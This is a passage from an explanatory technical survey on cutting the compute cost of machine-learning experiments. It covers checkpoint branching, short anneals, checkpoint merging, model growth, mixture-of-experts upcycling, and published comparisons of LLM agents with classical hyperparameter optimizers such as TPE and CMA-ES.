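Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran a stronger test by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Their models had 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The transformer's savings factor was 7.9 at an easy loss target and 29 at a harder one. The two designs had different scaling exponents, as in the crossing-curves example, but here the transformer was already ahead at the easy target. Removing several later improvements from the transformer barely changed its exponent. The benefit of most advances therefore seemed independent of scale, but the benefit of the largest one, the switch from LSTMs to transformers, grew with scale, and this growth was measurable even in very small models.

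Gundlach and colleagues also describe a case where small experiments misled the field. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law recommended allocating most additional compute to larger models and relatively little to more text. Later work traced the error to small test models, a parameter count that left out the embedding layer, and a fixed warmup length. The corrected rule, named after the Chinchilla model, increases model size and text in equal proportion. The two rules are about equally efficient within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, and the difference grows only at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 the correction improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7.

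### Finding the cause

A researcher can often tell why a small experiment might mislead before paying for a large one:

| Cause | Warning sign in small runs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The winner changes between repeat runs | Repeat close comparisons or average late checkpoints |
| Poor tuning | The winner changes with the learning rate | Tune each option separately, or compare data sets at a very small learning rate |
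| True scale dependence | The gap changes steadily from size to size | Test at several sizes and keep several finalists |
| Missing abilities | Small models score no better than guessing | Measure the probability of correct answers, or use a larger proxy |

Noise could explain more reversals than it seems to. If the true differences between data sets have a standard deviation 1.4 times that of repeat runs, then by the earlier formula for the share of pairs in the right order, noise alone puts 20% of pairs in the wrong order. DataDecide's error rate is about the same, so it is not by itself evidence that any data sets truly change order.

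It makes sense to check noise and tuning before fitting a trend, because Xin's comparison shows that a bad setting can produce a convincing trend in the wrong direction. Missing abilities are the hardest problem to work around. Measuring probabilities helps when a small model has partly learned a skill, but if nothing in its predictions relates to the skill, only a larger model can provide evidence.

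Testing at more sizes takes little extra compute. In the example with 64 candidates, adding proxies half and a quarter the size of the original ones, trained on proportionally less text, raises the compute for proxies from 0.64 full runs to 0.84. Training three finalists at full size instead of one adds another 2 full runs. Together, the two changes raise the total from 1.64 full runs to 3.84 and lower the savings factor over exhaustive testing from 39 to 17.

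## Reusing checkpoints instead of training from scratch

Testing options on a small proxy model saves compute, but the difference in size sometimes leads researchers to pick the wrong option. They can instead keep the model at full size and run the training that all the options share only once.

### One trunk, many branches

Suppose a researcher wants to compare ten choices for the last 10% of training, such as ten mixtures of text. Training a separate model for each takes 10 full runs. But the first 90% is the same every time, so the researcher can train this trunk once, save a checkpoint and train ten branches from it:

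0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.9 full runs

Including the trunk, the savings factor is 10/1.9, or 5.3. For the billion-parameter model, the comparison costs about $700 instead of $3,700. In general, comparing k options over the last fraction f of training takes as much compute as 1 − f + kf full runs. The savings factor rises toward a limit of 1/f as k grows. With 100 options for the last 10%, it is 9.2.

Cosine decay makes it hard to branch from a checkpoint, as it does to stop early, so a researcher who wants results for several training lengths has to train a separate model from scratch for each. Raising the learning rate again after a finished run makes the loss jump, and training recovers slowly.

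Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, tested a schedule that keeps the learning rate constant after warmup and lowers it to zero only in a short final phase. New runs can then branch off at any point in the constant phase. On a 210-million-parameter model, with decay over the last 20% of the steps, this schedule matched the best cosine schedule at different training lengths. In a run of 200,000 steps, a decay of 10,000 steps was almost enough to match cosine. A billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens averaged 46.2% on benchmarks, compared with 46.3% for cosine. Their test at 8 billion parameters covered only 12 billion tokens.

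Hägele and colleagues also recalculated the compute for the Chinchilla study, which trained models of many sizes for several lengths each. If every size needs runs of 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter, separate runs take 10 + 15 + 20 + 25 = 70 units. If the last 10% of each run is decay, a shared trunk takes 22.5 units and the four decays take 1 + 1.5 + 2 + 2.5 = 7, for a total of 29.5. This reduces compute by a factor of 2.4. They estimate the same ratio for the whole study, 2.36 × 10²³ operations instead of 5.59 × 10²³.

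### Judging data with short anneals

Developers of open models use branches mainly to judge data. They take a partly trained model and anneal it (decay its learning rate) on a mix that includes text from a new source. If the annealed model does better than one annealed on ordinary text, the source is probably worth including.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes such tests on a half-trained model with 8 billion parameters. Each test used 40 billion tokens, 30% from the new source and 70% from the usual mixture. By the 6ND formula, that is ten times the compute of the billion-parameter run, or about $3,700 per source. This figure excludes training the model to the halfway point, which took almost 190 times as much compute as one test, since the full run used about 15 trillion tokens. A researcher who trained a model only to run a few such tests would have to count that compute, but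 a developer who is training the model anyway can ignore it.

Shorter anneals save more compute. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports 19 "microanneals" on small sets of math data, each mixed with a similar amount of general text. Together they used 130 billion tokens, while 19 full anneals of 50 billion tokens each would have used 950 billion, or 7.3 times as many. While choosing data, the developers looked at only 200 of the 1,319 questions in their main math benchmark, to keep the rest as a fair test.

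For *Olmo 3*, the developers compared each microanneal of 5 to 10 billion tokens with one on web text alone, which separates the benefit of the new data from that of further training. They then tested promising sources together in full anneals of 100 billion tokens, because data that helps alone may not help in combination. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes finding bad data by looking for sudden jumps in loss during short runs on smaller models, with half the text from the new source.

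A trained model can also reveal differences that a small proxy misses. *Zyda-2* (2024) compared data sets by annealing a 2.7-billion-parameter model already trained on about 3 trillion tokens. The model already scored well above chance on MMLU before annealing, so its scores reflected changes in the data much more clearly than the scores of small models trained from scratch with similar compute.

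The measured gains can be tiny, however. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports training a late checkpoint of a smaller model on another 100 billion tokens, including 1 billion tokens of new multiple-choice questions. MMLU rose from 77.2% to 77.5%, and the score on a 30-problem math competition from 2024 rose from 53.3% to 56.7%, a gain of one problem.

A short anneal can also favor a source that does worse in longer anneals. Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2025), in *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model and annealed copies of it on 2 to 75 billion tokens, with 10% of the text from the source under test. For medical knowledge, web text rephrased by a language model worked better in short anneals, but filtered web text worked better in longer ones. The researchers suspect that the rephrased text was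 too repetitive to remain useful in large amounts.

To fix this, they anneal for several lengths and fit a scaling law to each source. The six runs together use about 147 billion tokens, roughly twice as many as the longest run alone. They justify the extra tokens by the cost of choosing wrongly, estimating that generating 100 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model costs $500,000 to $1 million. But the chip speed and price they assume give about $26,000, although chips usually generate text well below that speed. They ran each test of a new source only once per length.

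Ostapenko and colleagues also found that an anneal can teach the format of a test without its content. When they added MMLU-style multiple-choice questions to Wikipedia articles unrelated to medicine, scores on multiple-choice medical questions rose sharply. The added text made no visible difference when they instead measured the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question.

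### Averaging checkpoints instead of annealing

A developer may want to check many times during a run how good the model would be after a decay, but even a short decay takes compute. Checkpoint merging, which averages the parameters of several checkpoints from the constant phase, has a similar effect to a decay and takes almost no compute.

Let θ₀ be the parameters at one checkpoint, and let g₁, g₂ and g₃ be the changes over the next three intervals. The four checkpoints are θ₀, θ₀ + g₁, θ₀ + g₁ + g₂ and θ₀ + g₁ + g₂ + g₃. Their average is

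θ₀ + ¾g₁ + ½g₂ + ¼g₃

Averaging checkpoints equally makes later updates to the model count for less, as they would if the learning rate had fallen in a straight line. *WSM* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to choose unequal averaging weights that imitate other decay shapes. The match is only approximate, because a real decay would put the model on a different path and so produce different updates.

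Studies disagree on whether merging checkpoints works as well as decaying the learning rate. In tests by Hägele and colleagues at 210 million parameters, averaging checkpoints lowered the loss a lot, but not as much as decay did. ByteDance's *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a model with 1.3 billion active parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, then continuing one copy at a constant learning rate and annealing another, each for 250 billion tokens. Merged checkpoints from the constant-rate copy performed much better than the annealed copy early on and about as well later.

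Tian and colleagues started from a checkpoint at 10.2 trillion tokens and trained two versions, one merged and one annealed, for another 400 billion tokens. The merged model averaged 63.95% on benchmarks and the annealed model 62.67%. They picked the best-scoring checkpoint of each kind. Because they tried several merging windows, the merged version may have had more chances to score well by luck.

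The length of the decay may explain part of the disagreement. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that, in tests on a model with 3 billion active parameters, merging beat a real decay when it imitated one of about 500 billion tokens but gave no improvement when it imitated one of 1 or 1.5 trillion.

The developers used merging to track the progress of the main model, which trained on 25 trillion tokens. Throughout the constant phase, the best of three merged versions scored 2 to 4 points above the latest checkpoint. The developers estimate that measuring progress with real decays would have used about 4 trillion more tokens, or 16% of the training compute. The total would then have been 29 trillion tokens instead of 25 trillion, which gives a savings factor of 1.16. This estimate assumes that they would otherwise have run two decays of 1.5 trillion tokens and two of 0.5 trillion.

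Merging checkpoints spaced about 8 billion tokens apart worked well for ByteDance's smaller model, and a spacing of about 80 billion worked well for one with 10 billion active parameters. Early in training, wide spacing made the merged model worse than the latest checkpoint, because the merge included parameters that were still changing rapidly.

Merging can also improve the released model. The base model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is an average of its last six checkpoints and was better than any one of them. But *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) found only small gains from merging checkpoints after annealing. The likely reason, based on ByteDance's analysis, is that once the learning rate is very low, the checkpoints are so close together that their average hardly differs from any of them.

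*MergeMix* (2026) searches for data mixtures by averaging models. It trains a separate model for each of four subject areas, then averages the four in different proportions. Each average stands in for a model trained on data mixed in the same proportions, so testing another mixture requires only an evaluation. Whether this saves compute overall depends on how well the averages rank the mixtures.

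### Warm starts on new data

Branching from a trunk usually means moving forward through fresh text. A model that has already trained for many passes over a small data set behaves differently when more data arrives. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an image classifier on half of a data set until it stopped improving, then continued on all of it. This is a warm start. They compared the result with a new network trained on all the data from random parameters:

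| Classifier and update rule | Accuracy from random parameters | Accuracy after a warm start |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer network, SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| 18-layer network, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Logistic regression, SGD | 40.5% | 39.6% |

The 18-layer networks fitted their training images equally well and differed only on new images. A few passes over the first half of the data were enough to cause the difference. Ash and Adams also tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Some warm-started networks matched those trained from scratch, but they took about as long to train, apparently because they had forgotten most of what they learned in the first stage.

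A warm start from an old model could distort the results of an experiment on the value of additional data. If extra images would improve accuracy by 3 percentage points but the warm start lowers it by 4, a researcher who reuses the old model would see a 1-point drop and conclude that the images are harmful.

Ash and Adams repair the problem with a method they call shrink and perturb. Before training on the new data, they change every parameter θ to

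λθ + p

where λ is between 0 and 1 and p is a small random number. In a simple network with L layers and no added constants, shrinking multiplies the final scores by λᴸ. The ranking of the answers stays the same, but the network becomes less confident. Suppose a three-layer network gives one class a score 3 points above the only other, which means a probability of 95%. With λ = 0.6, the gap shrinks to 3 × 0.6³ = 0.65 and the probability to 66%.

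After an ordinary warm start, new examples produce much larger updates than old ones, and Ash and Adams attribute the damage to this imbalance. Shrinking the parameters lowers the model's confidence, which raises the loss on old examples, so they again produce sizeable updates. In a test that added 1,000 images at a time, shrinking with λ = 0.6 matched the accuracy of starting from random parameters each time and took much less training.

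The evidence comes from small networks trained without a learning-rate schedule until they fitted the data perfectly. Language models usually see most of their text once, so this damage is less likely in ordinary pretraining. It may matter more in experiments that repeat scarce text many times.

### Growing a small model

Checkpoints can also be useful when the new model is larger. Tianqi Chen, Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens introduced a method called Net2Net in 2015 that enlarges a trained network without changing its output. To widen a layer, it copies a neuron together with its incoming weights. If the neuron's output is h and its outgoing weight is w, it adds wh to the next layer. The copy also has the output h, so halving both outgoing weights leaves the sum unchanged:

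(w/2)h + (w/2)h = wh

Net2Net deepens a network by inserting layers that initially pass their input on unchanged. When a network is widened by copying neurons, exact copies would receive identical updates and stay identical, so later methods split the weights unevenly between copies or add noise.

Keeping the output unchanged when a model is enlarged doesn't seem to decide how well growth works for language models. Du, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Stacking Your Transformers*, trained a 400-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, enlarged it to 1.1 billion parameters in eight ways and continued training. They compared each version with a model trained from scratch with the same total compute. All four ways of widening the model were slower than starting from scratch. Widening by splitting neurons, as Net2Net does, was 0.7% slower, and the others were 14% to 18% slower.

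The best method was to stack copies of the whole model on top of one another, so that six layers become 24. This changes the model's output, because the second copy receives input it was not trained on, but it still sped up training by 49%. The small model must be trained first, since stacking an untrained one gave no benefit. After the same amount of further training, a model grown directly from 6 to 24 layers scored 2.4 points higher on average than one grown to 12 layers first.

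At 7 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the stacked model needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that the ordinary model reached after 300 billion. This reduced compute by a factor of 1.55, including the compute used to train the small model. The small model needed little compute because it had a quarter of the layers and was trained on 10 billion tokens, which takes as much compute as training the large model on 2.5 billion.

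The advantage shrank in longer runs. On a 410-million-parameter model, the speedup was 53% after 400 billion tokens and 31% after 700 billion. Du and colleagues fitted a curve to the difference in loss and expect some benefit to remain after 8 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as they trained on. They stopped their runs before the cosine learning-rate schedule finished, so their measurements don't show how much of the advantage would remain after the learning rate had fully decayed.

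### Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts

Upcycling converts an ordinary (dense) model into a mixture of experts, in which a small router in each layer sends each token through only a few of several alternative blocks, called experts. The developer makes the experts by copying the dense model's main processing block several times in each layer, keeps the other weights, and adds a router with random weights. The experts start out identical, so the output is initially the same whichever ones the router chooses. They gradually specialize with further training.

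Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, measured how long this head start lasts. They trained dense models with up to 1 billion parameters, upcycled them at different points and compared them with mixture-of-experts models trained from scratch. If D₁ is the number of tokens the dense model saw and D₂ the number after conversion, the loss that more training can still remove follows

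A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁)

The power of D₁ describes the head start, since a better-trained dense model begins with a lower loss, but the α₃ term makes that loss fall more slowly after conversion. Liew and colleagues suggest that copies of a very well-trained block start near a good solution and diverge from one another less easily. Their fitted exponent for D₂ is at most 0.085, compared with 0.161 for a model trained from scratch, so the latter improves faster and eventually catches up.

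They define a threshold for the case where D₁ and D₂ are equal. It is about 4 billion tokens for a model with eight experts, two active per token, made from a 1-billion-parameter dense model. Below the threshold, a model trained from scratch needs more than D₂ tokens to match the upcycled model. Above it, the model trained from scratch needs fewer than D₂, even though the upcycled model has trained on 2D₂ tokens in total. Their formula gives a threshold of just over 1 billion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter dense model, but this is outside the range they tested.

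The threshold comes much later for a dense model that has already trained for a long time. The following example applies their fitted laws to a billion-parameter dense model trained on 100 billion tokens. Each token takes 1.75 times as much compute in the mixture-of-experts model, so the dense training used as much compute as training the mixture-of-experts model on about 57 billion tokens.

| Tokens after conversion | Tokens from scratch for the same loss | Savings factor if the dense model is free | Savings factor with the dense model counted |
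|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 9 billion | 2.2 | 0.14 |
| 10 billion | 16 billion | 1.6 | 0.24 |
| 50 billion | 50 billion | 1.0 | 0.47 |

A short conversion can save compute for a developer who already has the dense model, but one who has to train it first uses several times as much compute as training from scratch would. Liew and colleagues also conclude that training from scratch is more efficient for developers who start with nothing. Exactly where the two loss curves cross is uncertain because they are nearly parallel around that point. When D₁ equals D₂, the losses predicted by the fitted laws differ by at most about 0.02 between 4 and 300 billion tokens, and the upcycling law's typical error is 0.015.

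The disagreement between two earlier studies fits this pattern. Aran Komatsuzaki and colleagues found in 2022 that a model trained from scratch needed 120% of the dense model's training to catch up, while Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2024 that it needed less than 100%. Liew and colleagues attribute the difference to model size and to how long the dense model had trained.

### Whether a new model would give the same answer

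A branch most directly tests changes that will also come late in the real run. If a developer plans to add math text in the last 10% of training, ten branches test almost exactly that. A new tokenizer, network design or web filter normally applies from the first step, and a branch can only test switching to it partway through. The trunk's earlier training may hide differences or put whatever departs from the old setup at a disadvantage.

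The timing of data raises the same problem, because an anneal can show that a source helps in the final phase without showing that this is the best place for it. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) calls saving the best text for the very end of training a flawed rule. The benefit may also depend on the model. Annealing on the training questions of a grade-school math benchmark raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 24%, but the gain was negligible for the 405-billion-parameter model.

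Further training after the branch can change the ranking of the options again. *No Second Run* (2026), which describes training a 30-billion-parameter model from scratch, warns that the ranking of base models doesn't predict the ranking after fine-tuning. Adding fine-tuning data to an anneal too early can raise scores at that point but leave less for later stages to improve. The team therefore fine-tunes each checkpoint briefly before judging it, which takes extra compute for every option.

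Sharing a trunk also makes small differences between options easier to detect, because some sources of chance affect every option alike. All ten branches in the first example started from the same random parameters and saw the same text in the same order for the first 90% of training. But repeating the branches can't show whether a different trunk would have favored another option. Training a second trunk and testing the best three options on it would add 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.2 full runs. This would raise the total from 1.9 to 3.1 full runs and lower the savings factor from 5.3 to 3.2.

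## Language models against classical optimizers at equal budgets

Checkpoints, early stopping and small proxy models reduce the compute each experiment uses. Running fewer experiments also saves compute, and an LLM might help with this because its training text included papers and code about machine learning. It can suggest a sensible learning rate before the first run, whereas Bayesian optimization starts with only the allowed range. Several groups have measured how much this knowledge helps by giving LLMs and classical optimizers the same number of runs or the same training time.

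### How an LLM takes part in a search

In the simplest arrangement, the prompt lists the hyperparameters, their ranges and the results so far, and the LLM replies with the next configuration to try. An LLM can also replace the Gaussian process in Bayesian optimization. In LLAMBO, which Tennison Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, the LLM reads earlier configurations with their losses and predicts how well new candidates will do. A third option is an agent that edits the training code, which allows changes that no list of hyperparameters includes.

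An LLM can also work alongside a classical optimizer. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Sara, an LLM agent that controls a Bayesian optimization program. Sara can look at the program's predictions, override its suggestions, narrow the search ranges or change the rule for choosing the next run. Without background knowledge of the problem, Sara matched standard Bayesian optimization, and hints in plain language improved its results.

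According to *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026), the basic difference between the two kinds of optimizer is that a classical method refits its parameters after every result, while an LLM's parameters stay fixed during the search and results reach it only as text in the prompt. The LLM starts with more knowledge but has no built-in procedure for turning results into better choices.

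### TPE and CMA-ES

Two classical methods appear in most of these comparisons. One is the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), the density-ratio method that BOHB combines with early stopping. Suppose TPE labels the best 5 of 20 results as good, and 4 of those 5 used a batch size of 64, compared with 3 of the other 15. The shares are 80% and 20%, a ratio of 4, so TPE favors that batch size in later runs.

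CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, draws configurations from a normal distribution:

x = μ + σz, where z ~ N(0, C)

The mean μ is the center of the search, σ is the step size and the covariance matrix C sets the shape of the distribution from which candidates are drawn. After each round of results, the method moves μ towards the best configurations and stretches C along directions that brought improvement. If good configurations combine a high learning rate with a large batch size, C changes so that new candidates with higher learning rates also tend to have larger batch sizes.

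### The autoresearch comparison

In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, an LLM agent repeatedly edits the training script of a language model with about 50 million parameters to lower its validation loss. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods on this task. Each search had 24 hours of training time on one H200 chip, enough for 288 complete five-minute runs, and was repeated with three random seeds. Every method started from Karpathy's configuration, which has a loss of about 0.991 bits per byte. The code-editing agent could change anything in the script, while the other methods tuned 14 of its hyperparameters.

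| Method | LLM | Best loss, mean ± standard deviation | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur (hybrid) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur (hybrid) | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | – | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | – | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | – | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
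| Code-editing agent | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, as in the original paper | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | – | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, as in a public software package | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent proposing hyperparameters | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

When the LLM only chose values for the 14 hyperparameters, it did about as well as random search or worse. Letting it edit the code worked much better, but the results depended on the model. With the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, the code-editing agent ended at a loss of 0.9910, almost the same as where it started. With the 27-billion-parameter version, the agent reached a lower loss, but classical methods reached that loss about four times as fast.

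Many of the differences near the top are too small to mean much. TPE and the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 differ by 0.0002, about a tenth of the standard error of that difference. Centaur with Opus 4.6 leads TPE by 0.0029, or 2.2 standard errors, which is not significant at the usual 95% level with three searches per method. Stronger models than Opus 4.6 are now available, so a code-editing agent might well beat TPE today.

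Running out of memory was a common failure because large models and batches didn't fit in the 80 GB that each run could use. Ferreira and colleagues gave failed runs a loss of 100 so that the optimizers would learn to avoid such configurations. TPE and CMA-ES did learn this, while both versions of LLAMBO failed about as often as random search despite seeing the earlier failures. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding these failures mattered more than searching widely.

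Runs that ran out of memory used little training time, however, because they stopped within 30 seconds. Random search still completed about 250 runs, compared with about 282 for TPE. Most of TPE's lead must therefore come from choosing better configurations among those that fit in memory. The agent that proposed hyperparameters almost never ran out of memory, but its proposals stayed so close to the starting configuration that they hardly improved on it.

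The 24 hours exclude the time the LLMs spent generating text. At the earlier price of $1.60 per GPU-hour, a five-minute run costs about $0.13. The code-editing agent writes out the whole script each time, so the LLM could account for a large share of the total cost. The LLM's cost would hardly matter for a run that costs $370. The comparison also left out Hyperband, BOHB and other methods that stop runs early.

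The final losses are also close. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, the gap between random search and Centaur with Opus 4.6 is equivalent to 31% more training compute, and the gap between TPE and Centaur is equivalent to 6% more.

### Centaur

Ferreira and colleagues designed Centaur to combine an LLM's knowledge with CMA-ES's record of the search. CMA-ES suggests a configuration for every run. On 30% of the runs, the LLM receives that suggestion along with CMA-ES's mean μ, step size σ and covariance matrix C, the five best configurations and the last 20 results, and it may replace the suggestion with its own. The 27-billion-parameter model replaced it every time. CMA-ES then updates its distribution from every result, including results from the LLM's configurations.

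In one case, CMA-ES suggested a batch of 61 sequences and attention over the full text in every layer. The LLM changed the batch to 64, which suits the chip better, and chose short-range attention, which needs less memory. The run beat every earlier run in that search. CMA-ES receives only numbers and would have had to find such patterns by trial and error.

In the same search, though, the LLM's suggestions set a new best less often than those from CMA-ES, in 6 of 88 runs (7%) compared with 18 of 187 (10%). The hybrid's advantage may come from mixing two different sources of candidates. With the 27-billion-parameter model, the hybrid also gave much more consistent results than CMA-ES alone.

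Ferreira and colleagues varied the LLM's share of the runs, with two searches for each share other than 30%:

| Share of runs the LLM chooses | Best loss, 0.8-billion-parameter LLM | Best loss, 27-billion-parameter LLM |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (CMA-ES alone) | 0.9785 | 0.9785 |
| 10% | 0.9744 | 0.9758 |
| 20% | 0.9748 | 0.9748 |
| 30% | 0.9766 | 0.9763 |
| 50% | 0.9768 | 0.9746 |
| 80% | 0.9849 | 0.9902 |

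With a 10% share, the smallest model came within 0.0005 of the result for Opus 4.6 at 30%, so it isn't clear that the hybrid needs a strong LLM. At 80%, both models did worse than CMA-ES alone. Brunzema and colleagues report that Sara, which has full control of its optimizer, substantially outperformed Centaur in their own tests.

### A head start from the default configuration

LLM advisors often look best in the first few runs. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, examined where that early lead comes from. They tuned standard classifiers on eight tabular data sets, with five repeats each, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the advisor. The table gives the average cross-validation accuracy of the best configuration so far:

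| Method | 1 evaluation | 3 | 5 | 12 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM advisor | 88.7% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 89.1% | – |
| TPE | 86.7% | 87.7% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| Random search | 83.7% | 87.1% | 88.2% | 89.2% | 90.0% |

Like many such systems, the advisor began by testing a fixed default configuration, in this case a random forest with 100 trees. This put it 5 percentage points ahead of random search after one evaluation, before the LLM had proposed anything. Random search needed more than five evaluations to match that result. Attributing the result to the LLM would give it a savings factor above 5, even though a person had written the configuration into the program.

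As a control, Rodrigues and colleagues had random search evaluate the same default first. With this control, the advisor led by 0.20 points after two evaluations, but the lead was gone after five, and random search was ahead by 0.37 points after 12. On held-out test data, the advisor's final choice was no better than the default.

The result depends partly on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max reached 89.9% after 12 proposals. TPE with the default would be at about 89.7% after 12 evaluations, based on the differences that Rodrigues and colleagues report, so the strongest LLMs may have kept a small lead. The vehicle data set accounts for almost all the variation between LLMs. Five of the seven LLMs tested stayed near the default's accuracy of 73.5% on it, while Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.7-max and random search all found configurations that reached about 82%.

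Some head starts do come from the LLM. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, 2026), a Claude Opus 4.6 agent chose the settings for fine-tuning a small language model to classify film reviews. The starting configuration was poor, and the agent's first round produced most of the improvement in all three searches. The agent averaged 92.4% test accuracy after about nine training runs, while TPE reached 92.2% after 20. That is a savings factor of about 2.2, although the difference in accuracy is only about two of the 872 test examples. The agent began by applying standard advice for this kind of fine-tuning, and a person could have used the same advice to give TPE a better starting point.

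In *Prior or Feedback?*, Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026) took neural networks that simulate physical equations and adapted them to new conditions. Each search method had 20 runs per search and no default configuration. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro found a better configuration than random search in all 36 searches, and a better one than the classical optimizer TPE in 35. Its typical first proposal beat 91.7% of random configurations. Random search needs about eight draws for an even chance of finding one that good.

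The LLM's proposals also depended on the scores of earlier configurations. When Chan and Mora Jimenez shuffled those scores among the configurations, the next proposal changed by roughly the equivalent of switching one of the 12 settings to a different option. Rewriting the same scores in scientific notation made no comparable difference. These tests do not show that responding to the scores improved the search.

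### Five runs per task

An LLM's prior knowledge should matter most when the budget allows only a few runs, because classical methods then have few results to learn from. *AgentHPOBench* tests this on 30 tasks from published research code, including language-model training, image classification and forecasting. Each method is given the result of a baseline configuration and then chooses five more runs, each with about a tenth of the original training budget.

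The score is 0 for matching the baseline and 1 for reaching the result that the original developers reported. On one pretraining task, the baseline loss is 4.344 and the reported loss 3.425, so a loss of 3.88 scores about 0.5. The scores are limited to between −1 and 1 and averaged over the tasks:

| Method | Best of the five runs | Fifth run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.469 | 0.407 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.347 | 0.305 |
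| Random search | 0.325 | −0.034 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.316 | 0.175 |
| TPE | 0.298 | −0.113 |
| BOHB's model without early stopping | 0.291 | 0.018 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 0.261 | 0.110 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.235 | 0.080 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.228 | 0.112 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.197 | 0.130 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.195 | 0.148 |

The benchmark's main score uses the fifth and last run, which makes the classical methods look very weak. Random search is no more likely to find its best configuration on the last run than on any other, and a researcher would keep the best of the five. Scored by the best run, random search beat TPE and all six of the smaller open-weight models run locally, of which Phi-4-14B was the best. Random search's lead over TPE could be due to chance.

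Of the six models tested through an online service, only Sonnet 4.6 had a clear lead. GPT-5.5 was ahead of random search by 0.022, with a 95% interval from −0.116 to 0.156. The benchmark ran each of these six models only once. The agents also had more information than the classical methods, including a description of the task and the training logs.

The LLMs still needed feedback. Without the results of its own earlier runs, Qwen3-32B's score for the fifth run fell from 0.148 to 0.052.

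DeepSeek-V4-Pro was no better than random search on *AgentHPOBench* but beat it every time in the tests by Chan and Mora Jimenez. They gave it 20 runs instead of five, let it reason at length, and had it produce three proposals for each run, then used the most typical one. The search space may also matter, because *AgentHPOBench* takes its options from the original training scripts and documentation, so a random draw may already be a reasonable configuration.

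A few smaller comparisons also favor LLM methods. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, the LLM tuner beat TPE, but each method was used for only one search. *LLMZero* (2026) compared an LLM-guided search with random and grid search for reinforcement learning on language models. The LLM-guided search had the best test score on all four tasks with comparable compute. But it could also change settings during training and stopped 56% to 70% of its runs early, so the LLM may not account for all of the improvement.

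The design of the agent can matter more than whether it uses an LLM. *ATTUNE* (2026) tuned large training runs for speed without changing the training objective. On one of the two models tested, its LLM agent's average gain was about three times that of the best alternative, a form of Bayesian optimization that skips configurations likely to run out of memory. A different LLM-agent system had a smaller average gain than ordinary TPE on both models.

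### Training an LLM to extrapolate from small runs

The LLMs in these comparisons weren't trained specifically to choose configurations. In *AutoLLMResearch*, Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to configure large experiments using results from smaller ones. They built LLMConfig-Gym, a collection of results from more than a million GPU-hours of experiments on network design, pretraining and reinforcement-learning hyperparameters, and data mixtures.

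The agent's prompt contains the best configurations from smaller models or shorter runs. The agent reasons about how the best settings should change with scale, proposes a configuration, gets the stored result and tries again, with a budget of one to five runs. Guo and colleagues first trained the agent to imitate successful searches, then used reinforcement learning to reward good proposals throughout the budget. They tested it on experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters or up to 20 billion tokens, larger than those it had trained on.

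The measure was regret, which is the gap between the best result found and the best possible one, divided by the gap between the best and worst results. A regret of 0 means the search found the best possible result.

| Version of the 4-billion-parameter agent | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Before training, without results from smaller experiments | 0.302 |
| Before training, with those results | 0.247 |
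| After reinforcement learning only | 0.190 |
| After imitation only | 0.144 |
| After both | 0.035 |

The trained agent also beat random search and larger LLMs, including GPT-5, that proposed configurations without this training. The comparison did not include μTransfer or fitted learning-rate formulas, the usual ways to carry settings to larger models.

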